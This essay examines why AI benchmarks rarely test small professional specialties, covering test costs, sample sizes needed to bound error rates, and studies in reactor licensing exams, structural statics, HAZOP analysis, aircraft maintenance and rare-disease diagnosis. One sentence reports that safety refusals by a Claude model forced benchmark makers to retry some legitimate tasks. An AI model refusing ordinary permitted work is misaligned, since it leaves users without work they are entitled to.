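The companies that make general-purpose models describe their abilities by broad field. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the company's newest general model as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's predecessor, Fable 5, was "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". That statement compares Fable 5 with other models on tests the company chose, and a structural engineer can't tell from it whether anyone tested the model on an old floor.

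OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known professional test among the benchmarks in the two audits. Experienced professionals wrote its 220 tasks, which OpenAI drew from the occupations that contribute most to gross domestic product. Wang and colleagues found that GDPval covered 11 of the 23 job families, as many as any benchmark they audited. By design, it leaves out occupations with little economic weight, so a laboratory could raise its GDPval score every few months without learning anything about a field such as nuclear criticality safety.

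Medicine gets more detail. OpenAI's physician reviewers have 30 areas of focus, but the 99.6% figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians was still a single average. Publishing the number of test cases in each specialty, and how many the model got wrong, would be more useful to specialists. Even a count of zero would help, since a doctor would then know that a condition was untested and could weigh the model's answer accordingly.

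### Does general ability carry over?

Developers can reply that specialist tests are unnecessary because models improve in all fields at once. On this view, a hospital that wants the best model for a rare disease should choose the best model overall, and a specialist test would only confirm that choice at great expense.

There is good evidence that models rank similarly on different benchmarks. Krishnan and colleagues compared the ranking of models on ORQA with their ranking on GDPval, which tests long projects instead of short factual questions. For the five models tested on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With five models, 0.90 means that the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. Across eleven models, ORQA's correlation with a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis was 0.92.

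*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 615 questions from business-school cases. The same disciplines were easy or hard for three leading models. OpenAI's models gained about 23 percentage points in two years, and the gains weren't confined to numerical questions. Sun and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strengths and weaknesses across broad fields.

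General scores are a sensible way to decide which models to try first. They are much less useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, because a model could rank first in every specialty and still be too unreliable to use in some of them. On ORQA, the leading models correctly answered 78–80% of questions for healthcare practitioners but only 36–43% of those for office and administrative jobs. That gap is probably too large to be chance, although the office questions may have been harder.

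Scores can also fall sharply between tests that look alike. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. It passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that an agent can attempt from the command line. Those tasks are longer and harder as well as more specialised, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of specialisation alone. But when Sun and colleagues examined the failures of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, they found that it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach in about three-quarters of them. They concluded that the agent lacked knowledge of the field more often than skill in carrying out the steps.

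Scores in one field also don't always show which of two good models is better in another. In the talk that Snorkel AI hosted, the *Agents' Last Exam* team said that a Claude model that leads on coding benchmarks fell well behind GPT-5.5 on tasks in life science and visual media. They attributed this partly to gaps in the model's abilities in those fields and partly to safety refusals, which had forced them to retry some tasks.

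Patel and colleagues' results suggest that similar averages can hide a practical difference. When graders gave credit for each correct part of an answer, the three models scored 82% to 88%, within 7 points of each other. When an answer had to contain everything on the marking scheme, the gap grew to almost 18 points, and even the best model met that standard on only 49.6% of questions. Such strict marking can be unfair to a good business analysis that takes a different approach. In a safety review, though, missing a single hazard may lead to a death, even if the rest of the list is excellent.

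Scores that move together also make one model less useful for checking another. Krishnan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to get the same ORQA questions right and wrong, with a correlation of 0.94. The same answer from both models therefore gives a doctor less reassurance than two independent opinions would. Unusually, many ORQA questions are either easy or very hard for nearly every model, which raises the correlation, so agreement may be somewhat more informative on ordinary questions.

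## Why small specialties go untested

Writing a good test for a specialty costs about the same whether the specialty has 500 practitioners or 500,000. A smaller specialty can bring in less income to cover that cost, so a company that tests its model only where it expects to profit will leave small specialties out.

### What a specialist test costs

Most of the money for a test pays for experts' time. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of AI agents on business spreadsheets. For each task, two reviewers who had not written it tried to solve it from the instructions alone, and a senior expert settled any remaining disagreement. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) puts pay for the experts who wrote and checked GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at about $100 an hour. At that rate, the experts' time on the spreadsheet test would have cost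 about $150,000.

Some of the work of writing test cases is wasted. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for law, primary care, investment banking and management consulting. Contributors started 300 cases, but reviewers approved only 200, or 50 for each profession.

Estimates of the cost per question or task vary widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval would have cost about $566,000, or $430 per task, if its reviewers had earned the normal wage for their occupations. The estimate assumes 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five reviewers per task and 109 minutes per review. It is probably too low because it leaves out the time spent writing the tasks.

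In medical education, *Automated Item Generation* cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for one multiple-choice question, and *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS* puts the work at around 24 hours. In *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) valued a collection of 510 labelled contracts at over $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract, by pricing every page review at a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour. The Atticus Project, the nonprofit behind the collection, presumably spent much less, because law students did the labelling and experienced lawyers checked it.

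The spending continues after the experts finish writing, because someone has to mark each new model's answers. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours marking legal work, time valued in the study at $48,500. Fennelly and colleagues ran every model three times on each case, and the scores differed between runs by 12 percentage points on average. Keeping tasks private adds to the cost, because Sun and colleagues plan to move some of their private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old ones, so they will keep needing new tasks.

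### The break-even calculation

A vendor breaks even on a specialist test when

N × s × v × T = F + k × m

where N is the number of practitioners in the field, s is the share who become customers because of the test, v is the yearly profit from each of them, and T is the number of years the test stays useful. On the cost side, F is the cost of writing the test, k is the number of model versions the vendor tests, and m is the cost of testing each one.

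The figures below are illustrative. Suppose the test has 300 cases and each takes an expert eight hours to write, at $100 an hour. Writing the test then costs $240,000, or $800 per case, which is between the estimates for GDPval and for medical exam questions. If an expert needs half an hour to mark each answer, testing one model version costs $15,000. Testing four versions a year for three years costs $180,000, bringing the total to $420,000. Suppose also that 5% of practitioners subscribe because of the test, each adding $100 a year in profit.

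| | Field of 500 | Field of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | 25 | 25,000 |
| Profit from them over three years | $7,500 | $7,500,000 |
| Cost of the test | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Gain or loss | –$412,500 | +$7,080,000 |

On these assumptions, the vendor breaks even in a field of 28,000 practitioners. A different guess about the share of new customers would change that number considerably, but the vendor would still lose money in the small field. Even if all 500 practitioners subscribed because of the test, they would bring in only $150,000.

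A higher price could make testing worthwhile. The vendor would need a profit of $5,600 a year from each of its 25 new customers, and an engineering firm might pay enough for a tool it depends on. But at that price the firm would probably expect a product made for its field. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone at one price can't charge these customers more.

A large AI company could also absorb a loss of $412,500 without much trouble. Absorbing that loss in each of a thousand small fields would be harder, since the total would exceed $400 million, and there are thousands of rare diseases alone. OpenAI, for example, limited GDPval to occupations with high total pay.

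The calculation probably understates the problem for small fields, because it assumes that experts are equally easy to hire everywhere. Fennelly and colleagues used 18 to 20 experts for each profession. Twenty people are 4% of a field of 500, and some of them must review the others' work without having helped to write it. In a field that small, the reviewers may well have trained with the people whose work they review and share their mistakes. Even in larger medical specialties, clinicians with time to write exam questions are hard to find, according to *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*.

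### Cheaper ways to write a test

Many professions already have licensing examinations that a developer could give to its model. At $1,500 to $2,500 per question, reusing 300 existing questions would save $450,000 to $750,000. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) reused existing material on a larger scale, drawing 6,889 questions on legal documents from four collections that legal experts had already labelled, including the contracts from the Atticus Project.

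Examiners have reason to refuse, however. They keep their questions secret to reuse them, and a question that leaks to a developer may end up in a model's training data. Exams also exist mainly where there are enough candidates. Nuclear reactor operators have their own exam, but a disease with forty known patients might get one question in a general medical exam, if any. Even a good exam result is hard to interpret for a model. Human candidates who pass have usually also worked under supervision, and an overall pass mark doesn't show how often a candidate makes dangerous mistakes.

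Language models can draft new test questions at little cost. For *FinInteract* (2026), a test on ambiguous financial questions, model fees came to 31 cents per accepted question, or about $54 for all 173. That excludes the cost of having people spot-check 10–20% of them. Wan and colleagues estimate that they could produce at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations for less than $1,000 in total, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval.

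Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better. Their own scores ranked models in roughly the same order as GDPval, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. But they had a language model judge whether each answer was better or worse than a reference model's. Such scores can rank models but don't give an error rate.

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answers. If 3 of 300 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to have an error rate of 1%. For *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft many of their nuclear engineering questions from a textbook, but they still removed the unclear ones by hand. When Krishnan and colleagues compared their automatic filter with two human checkers, the two agreed on which questions were good only about 67% of the time. They also excluded research papers as sources, because papers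 report findings rather than rules that a practitioner must follow. That makes sense for a licensed trade, but some rare diseases have few sources other than research papers.

Marking raises the same problem. A panel of three language models agreed with experts on 89% of the marking criteria in APEX, although nobody had double-checked the experts' marks. That is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but an 11% disagreement rate is too high to show that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time.

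If language models wrote the whole test for free and experts still marked the answers, the vendor in the example would spend $180,000, more than the $150,000 it would earn if all 500 people in the field subscribed. If language models also marked the answers, the test would cost very little, but nobody who knew the field would have confirmed that the test was right.

### How many cases a test needs

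The example used 300 cases because that is roughly the number needed to show an error rate below 1%. Suppose a model's true error rate is p and the cases are independent. The probability that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 – p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 – p) ≈ 3/p

Turned round, this means that if a model makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at 299 cases for a rate of 1%. A clinic that collected its own cases would take a very long time to reach that number, and so would a group of clinics:

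| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | One clinic with 3 cases a year | Twenty such clinics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 299 | 100 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 years | 50 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 years | 500 years |

Even the twenty clinics would need five years to rule out an error rate of 1%, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. Experts could instead invent as many cases as the budget allows. But invented patients have no real outcomes to check against, so the right answers would rest on the experts' opinion. Invented cases may also be tidier than real ones.

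Three hundred cases may not be enough even for a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. With one error, the test would need 473 cases in total to show a rate below 1%, and with two errors, 628. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates a different kind of AI system, reports that meeting a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

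Many specialist tests are much smaller than this. A model that answers 40 of 50 questions correctly scores 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. This interval uses the Wilson method, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual textbook formula makes small tests look more precise than they are. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but by the 3/n rule the model could still be wrong 6% of the time.

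It is also hard to tell the best models apart with a small test. Mercor, the company behind APEX, publishes a leaderboard on which five leading models score between 55.7% and 59.8%. The margins of error are 8 to 9 points either way, so a specialist couldn't use those scores to choose between the models.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. If an expert turns one old patient record into ten questions, an error about the disease may lead a model to get all ten wrong, so they provide much less information than questions about ten different patients would. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard error bars were also unreliable for small tests with groups of related questions. Small fields are especially likely to have such tests, because their experts have few real cases to draw on.

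A single test for several related fields would spread the cost. Under the earlier assumptions, ten fields of 500 practitioners would bring in $75,000, still well short of $420,000. Each field would also have only 30 of the 300 cases, so even a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of about 10% in that field. The 1% bound would apply to each field only if the model were equally reliable in all ten. That may be a fair assumption for fields that share a design code, but not for ten unrelated diseases. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues describe, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

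### Rare errors that do serious harm

An error rate counts a misspelt drug name and a fatal dose equally. If a model makes an error in 1% of its answers, and one in a hundred of those errors is dangerous, then one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 test cases with no dangerous answers. Writing that many cases at $800 each would cost $24 million.

A clean result on a smaller test is weak evidence about errors this rare, because it does little to distinguish one error rate from another. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible rates of harmful answers. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would give none 77% of the time.

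Small tests are much better at exposing bad models than at confirming good ones. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 96% chance of making at least one error in 30 cases. Under the earlier assumptions, a 30-case test would cost $42,000 over three years, a tenth of the price of the full test. The vendor would still lose money on it in a field of 500, but a hospital or professional society might be able to afford it. A society could then tell its members which models to avoid, though it couldn't vouch for the ones that passed.

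### Why practitioners do not pay for the test

Suppose each of the 500 practitioners would gain $1,000 from knowing how reliable the model is in their field. Together they would gain $500,000, which is more than the $420,000 the test costs, and an equal share of the cost would be $840 each. But no practitioner would pay for the whole test to gain $1,000, and each would do best if the others paid and published the result. Economists call such a result a public good, because people who don't pay can still use it and their use leaves no less for anyone else. Charging for access wouldn't help much, since one subscriber could easily tell the others the score.

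Vendors have a similar reason to wait. A company that publishes its test gives its rivals a free way to check and improve their models, and may discover that a rival's model does better.

People sometimes contribute without pay. Twelve experienced attorneys worked pro bono on *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for testing how well AI finds useful contract clauses, though the students who helped them were paid $20 to $35 an hour. Outside experts submitted 960 of the 1,490 tasks that Sun and colleagues collected, and the team commissioned the other 530. So the public-good argument doesn't show that nobody will write a test, but volunteers are easier to find in a large profession. If one practitioner in 5,000 were willing to do the work, a field of 500,000 would have about 100 volunteers, while a field of 500 would probably have none.

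Practitioners in small specialties also see too few cases to learn from experience how reliable a model is. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a doctor who asks it about a common condition 20 times a week will get about two wrong answers a week, while a doctor who asks it about three cases of a rare disease in a year has a 73% chance of getting no wrong answers. Even when the model is wrong, the doctor may not find out, because the correct diagnosis can take years to emerge or never emerge. Similarly, an old floor that an engineer has wrongly passed as safe may stand for decades without carrying the load that would reveal the mistake.

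Three correct answers in a row are compatible, at the same 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 63%. But the doctor with three cases will probably trust the model more after a year without a visible error.

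## Tests in nuclear, structural and process engineering

The US nuclear regulator has published years of its examination papers, which researchers have used to test a model's knowledge of reactors. Researchers in other small engineering fields have relied on textbook problems, maintenance manuals or a drawing of a single plant. Models answer most of the examination-style questions correctly. But older models listed many invalid plant hazards, and ChatGPT has given both right and wrong answers to the same structural problem.

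### The reactor operators' examination

Reactor operators in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until 2021, candidates sat the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which had 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2026, on 14 of the exam's papers. These were all the papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types. The NRC had deleted three questions, which left 697. Gemma answered 51.94% of them correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and passed none of the papers.

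The team then tried two ways of improving Gemma. The first was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from one field. The team used 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, after removing any whose wording matched a test question. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote a step-by-step explanation of each correct answer, and the team trained Gemma to reproduce the explanations. The second was retrieval, which adds reference text to the question without changing the model. A search program looked through seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks for passages that shared the question's rarer words, and placed the four best matches before the question.

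| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Questions right | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 |
| With retrieval | 62.3% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 79.8% | 8 |

Fine-tuning made the larger difference. The eight passes slightly overstate the benefit, because they came from the best of five fine-tuned versions that the team tried on the same papers. The other versions each passed four or five papers, and a plant that had to choose before seeing the results might have picked one of those.

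The best version raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 83%, but it scored 68% on the 136 questions with a figure, compared with 71% for the original model. The team had not retrained the part of the model that processes images, which is a serious limitation in a field that depends on piping diagrams.

Whether the best version "passed" depends on how the scores are combined:

| Reactor type | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All questions | Papers passed |
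|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 88% | 74% | 79.6% | 78% | 80% | 74% | 88% | 80.2% | 3 of 7 |
| Boiling water | 68% | 84% | 77.6% | 82% | 82% | 80% | 81.6% | 79.3% | 5 of 7 |

Averaged over all questions, the model passes for pressurised water reactors and fails for boiling water reactors. Counted by exams passed, it did better on boiling water reactors. Two scores of 88% raised the pressurised water average, but a candidate can't use the extra marks to make up for a 78% in another year. A score of 68% in 2015 lowered the boiling water average, although it meant only one failed exam.

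Hwang and colleagues prefer to count the exam papers the model passed, because the NRC judged people that way. The model does not look reliable by either method. If it had a 79.77% chance of getting each question right, it would pass between seven and eight of the 14 papers on average, so its eight passes add little information beyond its average score. An operator who used it would get a wrong answer to about one question in five.

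The 68% paper also shows how fine-tuning can leave gaps. On that paper, the original model scored 3.7 points below its boiling-water average, while the best fine-tuned version scored 11.3 points below its own. The team concluded that the training questions probably didn't cover some of the paper's topics well enough. Leaked questions are less likely to be a problem. The NRC wrote some questions by altering old ones, so near-copies could have remained in the training set, but leaving out 93 suspect questions hardly changed the average and raised the number of passes to nine.

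The strongest hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, might well pass all 14 papers, but the team did not test them because many plants couldn't use them. Utilities and national laboratories are often not allowed to send text about a plant to an outside company, and some of their systems have no network connection. Regulators also expect to be able to inspect a model's parameters, its training data and the documents it searches. The fine-tuned Gemma ran on a single workstation.

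### Nuclear facts, terms and calculations

In 2026, Yuchi and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested nine models on their 1,239 nuclear engineering questions. Of these, 750 were true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 asked for a number, and 283 asked for a term or short phrase, such as "isotopes" for nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons.

| Model | True or false | Numbers | Terms | All |
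|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 72% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 67% | 82% | 78% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79% | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 57% | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 3% | 52% | 35% |

A score of 80% on true-or-false questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 80%. The calculation questions separate the models more clearly, even though any answer within 15% of the correct number counted as right.

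However, the calculation scores may be too low. The prompt required models to give the number without any reasoning, which is a poor way to do a calculation with several steps. The team's published settings also cut off a numerical answer at the first full stop, so 0.05 would become 0. If the team ran the test with those settings, it marked some correct answers wrong.

The most useful result for a plant that has to run its own model is that the open-weight gpt-oss-120B matched GPT-5.4 overall and beat it on calculations. The test doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026.

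### Structural answers that change between attempts

Structural engineers often calculate the forces at a beam's supports. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) gave two older OpenAI models a simple case. A six-metre beam rests on support A, two metres from its left end, and support B, at its right end. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre covers the two metres to the left of A.

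The load adds up to 40 kN and acts one metre to the left of A. It pushes the left end down, so the right end tries to rise and B has to hold it down. B is four metres from A, so balancing the turning forces about A gives

4B = –40, so B = –10 kN

The forces at the two supports must add up to 40 kN, with A pushing up on the beam with 50 kN and B holding it down with 10 kN. GPT-4o's answer was 10 kN up at A and 30 kN up at B, and o1-preview's was 30 kN up at A and 10 kN up at B. Both pairs add up to 40 kN, but neither balances the turning forces. An engineer who trusted either answer might design B only to hold the beam up, and the beam could then lift off it.

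This beam is statically determinate, so balancing the forces is enough to find the answer. Suppose a builder adds a third support, M, halfway between A and B. There are now three unknown forces but still only two equations. Forces of 50, 0 and –10 kN at A, M and B satisfy both equations, but so do 65, –30 and 5 kN, and countless other combinations. The beam is now statically indeterminate, so the engineer must also consider how it bends.

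Without M, the beam would rise at that point by 40/EI, where EI is its bending stiffness. A downward force P at M would lower it by 4P/3EI. If M is rigid and holds the beam level, the two movements cancel:

4P/3EI = 40/EI, so P = 30 kN

The correct forces are therefore 65 kN upwards at A, 30 kN downwards at M and 5 kN upwards at B. Checking that the forces balance would not have exposed the wrong answer of 50, 0 and –10 kN.

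Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University, writing in STRUCTURE magazine, tested versions of GPT-5 on five statically indeterminate problems. They made three separate attempts at each problem, giving ChatGPT a picture of the structure and the prompt "Think thoroughly, satisfy governing physics and compatibility requirements, and solve this." They also solved every problem by hand, and used a second method whenever ChatGPT's answer differed from theirs.

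ChatGPT read the drawings correctly, including the lengths, loads and supports. It then chose a standard textbook method and wrote and ran a program to apply it. On one problem it used three different methods in three attempts. Its answers were often wrong, sometimes by a lot, even on problems it had solved correctly in another attempt. Dowell and Shajihan gave it no help after the first prompt and think guidance would have improved the results. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026, so the failure rate has probably fallen since.

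GPT-5's mistakes on structures presumably came from setting up the problem, and bad arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause. When Hope and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times to multiply a mass by an acceleration, its answers were off by an average of 13.7%, but every answer was correct once they told it to use a program for the calculations. GPT-5 wrote its own programs and still got structures wrong.

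Many benchmark scores don't show this kind of variation. Hwang and colleagues set Gemma to always choose the most likely next word, which gives the same answer on each run. Yuchi and colleagues ran each model three times and got very similar averages, but a model can get different questions right on each run and still have the same average. An engineer who asks only once won't see the variation either. Asking three times takes little effort, and if the answers differ, at least one is wrong, though answers that agree may all contain the same mistake.

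Bekele (2026), in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, proposes that the language model work out what the engineer needs and pick a method, while a separate program does the calculation using a published formula that the engineer can inspect. The same inputs then always give the same result. Bekele's team checked its program against the European Commission's worked example of a foundation design, and the results matched closely. This is good evidence for the program, though it comes from the people who built it, and the language model could still give the program the wrong soil strength.

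### Hazard studies for chemical plants

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a common way to look for what could go wrong in a chemical plant. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes four steps. The organisers set the scope and bring together a team of experts, who divide the plant into parts. For each part, the team considers how conditions such as flow or pressure could depart from the design, then identifies the hazards, their causes and ways to prevent them. For a pipe that fills a tank, for example, the team might ask what happens if the flow is too high. A stuck valve could cause this and make the tank overflow, which an automatic shut-off could prevent.

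In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and had each write a full HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid. Gemini listed the most, about 34 per worksheet, so an engineer would have had to pick out the roughly 7 to 13 that were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as telling staff to check a valve, which give no protection if somebody forgets, whereas a relief valve still works.

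The high similarity scores are probably due to shared vocabulary. Most hazard studies mention blocked pipes and failed valves, so a worksheet can look right without fitting the plant. The share of valid scenarios also doesn't count real hazards that the worksheet missed. The models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are old. Newer ones would probably do better, but this study can't show by how much.

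Better tests are difficult to build because real hazard studies are scarce. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, built a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They had too few industrial studies to compare the rows with, so they compared versions of the system with one another and asked experts for their opinion. If an expert needed five minutes to check each row, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours.

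Much of the other work consists of single cases. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), for instance, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues used elaborate prompts to analyse a portable water plant and had experts on the system review the results. The car industry has a larger test, *SAFARI* (2026), which evaluates several leading models on real hazard analyses from industry. In these analyses, engineers rate how severe a hazardous event would be, how often people are exposed to it and how well those people could control it. Comparable examples are probably easier to collect for cars than for chemical plants of many different designs, because carmakers share an international standard for this work.

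Process engineers have asked for better evidence. In *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, Jamieson describes an early HAZOP tool that his company built on a language model. The tool sometimes suggested failures that weren't credible, however carefully the developers wrote the prompts. More than 150 companies signed up for a free trial, but many users said they would start relying on it only after seeing that it worked across a range of applications.

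### Aircraft maintenance and ground operations

Tests on aircraft maintenance allow a comparison between common and less common equipment. For *CAMB* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues collected 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them about particular types of aircraft. The model with the best overall score was Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at 68.9%. These are some of its results, with those of Claude Opus 4:

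| Aircraft | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, mechanical | 82% | 69% |
| Boeing 737NG, mechanical | 76% | 65% |
| Boeing 767, mechanical | 65% | 65% |
| Dornier 328 | 63% | 63% |
| Gulfstream IV | 60% | 67% |
| Hawker 800XP | 54% | 58% |

Qwen scored 28 points lower on the Hawker, a business jet, than on the A320, one of the world's most common airliners. No model reached 60% on the Hawker. A likely reason is that far more has been written about the A320, which would suggest that models do worse in small specialties generally. But the Hawker questions may be harder, and Claude's scores varied much less between aircraft. Claude did better on the Gulfstream, another business jet, than on the Boeing 737. Zhang and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

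Finding faults was difficult for models even on common airliners. One test used 50 real repair cases from the A320 and Boeing 737, each turned into a diagram that led from the symptom to the cause, and asked models to work out each step. Qwen scored 58% and Claude Opus 4 scored 36%.

One of the multiple-choice questions asks where a certain power control component is installed. A mechanic shouldn't answer that from memory, because technicians have to follow the manufacturer's manual or other approved instructions. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that technicians spend 20% to 40% of their time searching for information. The team built a search tool for the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a small propeller plane, and tested it on 400 questions. The correct page was among the first five results 93% of the time. For the other 7%,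 GPT-4.1, the older model that wrote the answers, worked from the wrong pages. A technician can at least open the page and check, which is harder to do when the model answers from memory.

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground handling and aviation rules. GPT-5.5 came first with 82.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.0%. The best score in early 2025 had been about 75%, so progress was slow by the standards of AI. Aviation professionals scored about 95%, but that figure comes from an informal conference quiz in which a small number of visitors answered some of the questions.

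Models did worst on US regulations, where on average 53% of their answers were marked wrong, compared with 23.5% for international rules. Some of those answers were right, because the marking key contained errors. Brooker and Hughes checked the questions that nearly every model failed and found two with the wrong answer in the key and several more that they suspected. Such errors limit how high any model can score and may explain part of the slow progress. The benchmark covers business operations, and its makers don't propose using generative AI for safety-critical functions.

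### What the questions leave out

The NRC's fundamentals examination did not cover a plant's own rules, technical specifications or emergency procedures. Operators also had to pass a written examination on their plant and an operating test. A model that scored 100% on all 14 papers might still be unable to identify which valve to close during a leak at a particular plant.

A local rule can differ from common practice. One of the aviation questions was where ground staff must place a safety cone when an aircraft arrives. Nearly every model chose the wingtips, as many airports do, but the manual behind the question requires a cone under the tail. A worker at that airport would need the manual, however accurate the model was about airports in general.

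Tests can also go out of date when rules change. The newest NRC paper in the test by Hwang and colleagues is from March 2021, but its age hardly matters for thermodynamics. A test on structural design codes would need checking whenever a new edition came out, and a model that had learned mostly from the old edition could give an outdated answer.

Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether a model notices that something is missing. At least four of the aviation questions refer to a figure that the models never saw. Brooker and Hughes kept these as very hard questions, so a model earned a mark if it worked out what the figure must have shown. An engineer should ask for the figure. Models can sometimes ask for missing information. When Hope and colleagues asked GPT-4o to calculate a force without giving the acceleration, it asked for it. But that gap was easy to spot because the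 formula was in the prompt.

Sensor readings can indicate a hazard without breaking any explicit rule. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 sets of sensor readings. The models were almost perfect at noticing when one sensor had passed its safety limit, but they consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its limit. All five were older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so performance may have improved since.

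## Tests on rare diseases and small areas of law

Medicine allows a more direct test of small fields than engineering does, because researchers can sort patients by how common their disease is. In one comparison, small models ranked the right disease first for about 40% of patients with less-rare diseases, but for fewer than 5% of those with ultra-rare ones. Larger models' accuracy also fell by more than half. Other studies report much better results, often because the models had the doctors' notes or could search for information.

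### Accuracy by how common the disease is

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 records from a public collection of patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each record lists the patient's findings in standard codes, such as "seizures" or "short stature", without the original case report. The team gave each model the list and asked for the five most likely diseases, in order. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000 and less-rare otherwise.

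| System | Right disease first, less-rare | Right disease first, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small open-weight models | 33–41% | 1.4–4.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, also small | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

A hospital can run the small models on its own computers. Even among ultra-rare diseases, the models' accuracy depended on how rare the disease was. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 18.2% of patients whose disease affects one to nine people per million, and for 0.4% of those with even rarer diseases, such as one with forty known patients.

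With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the other 90 were harder to diagnose. For the patients that both versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points, about half the apparent gain in the table.

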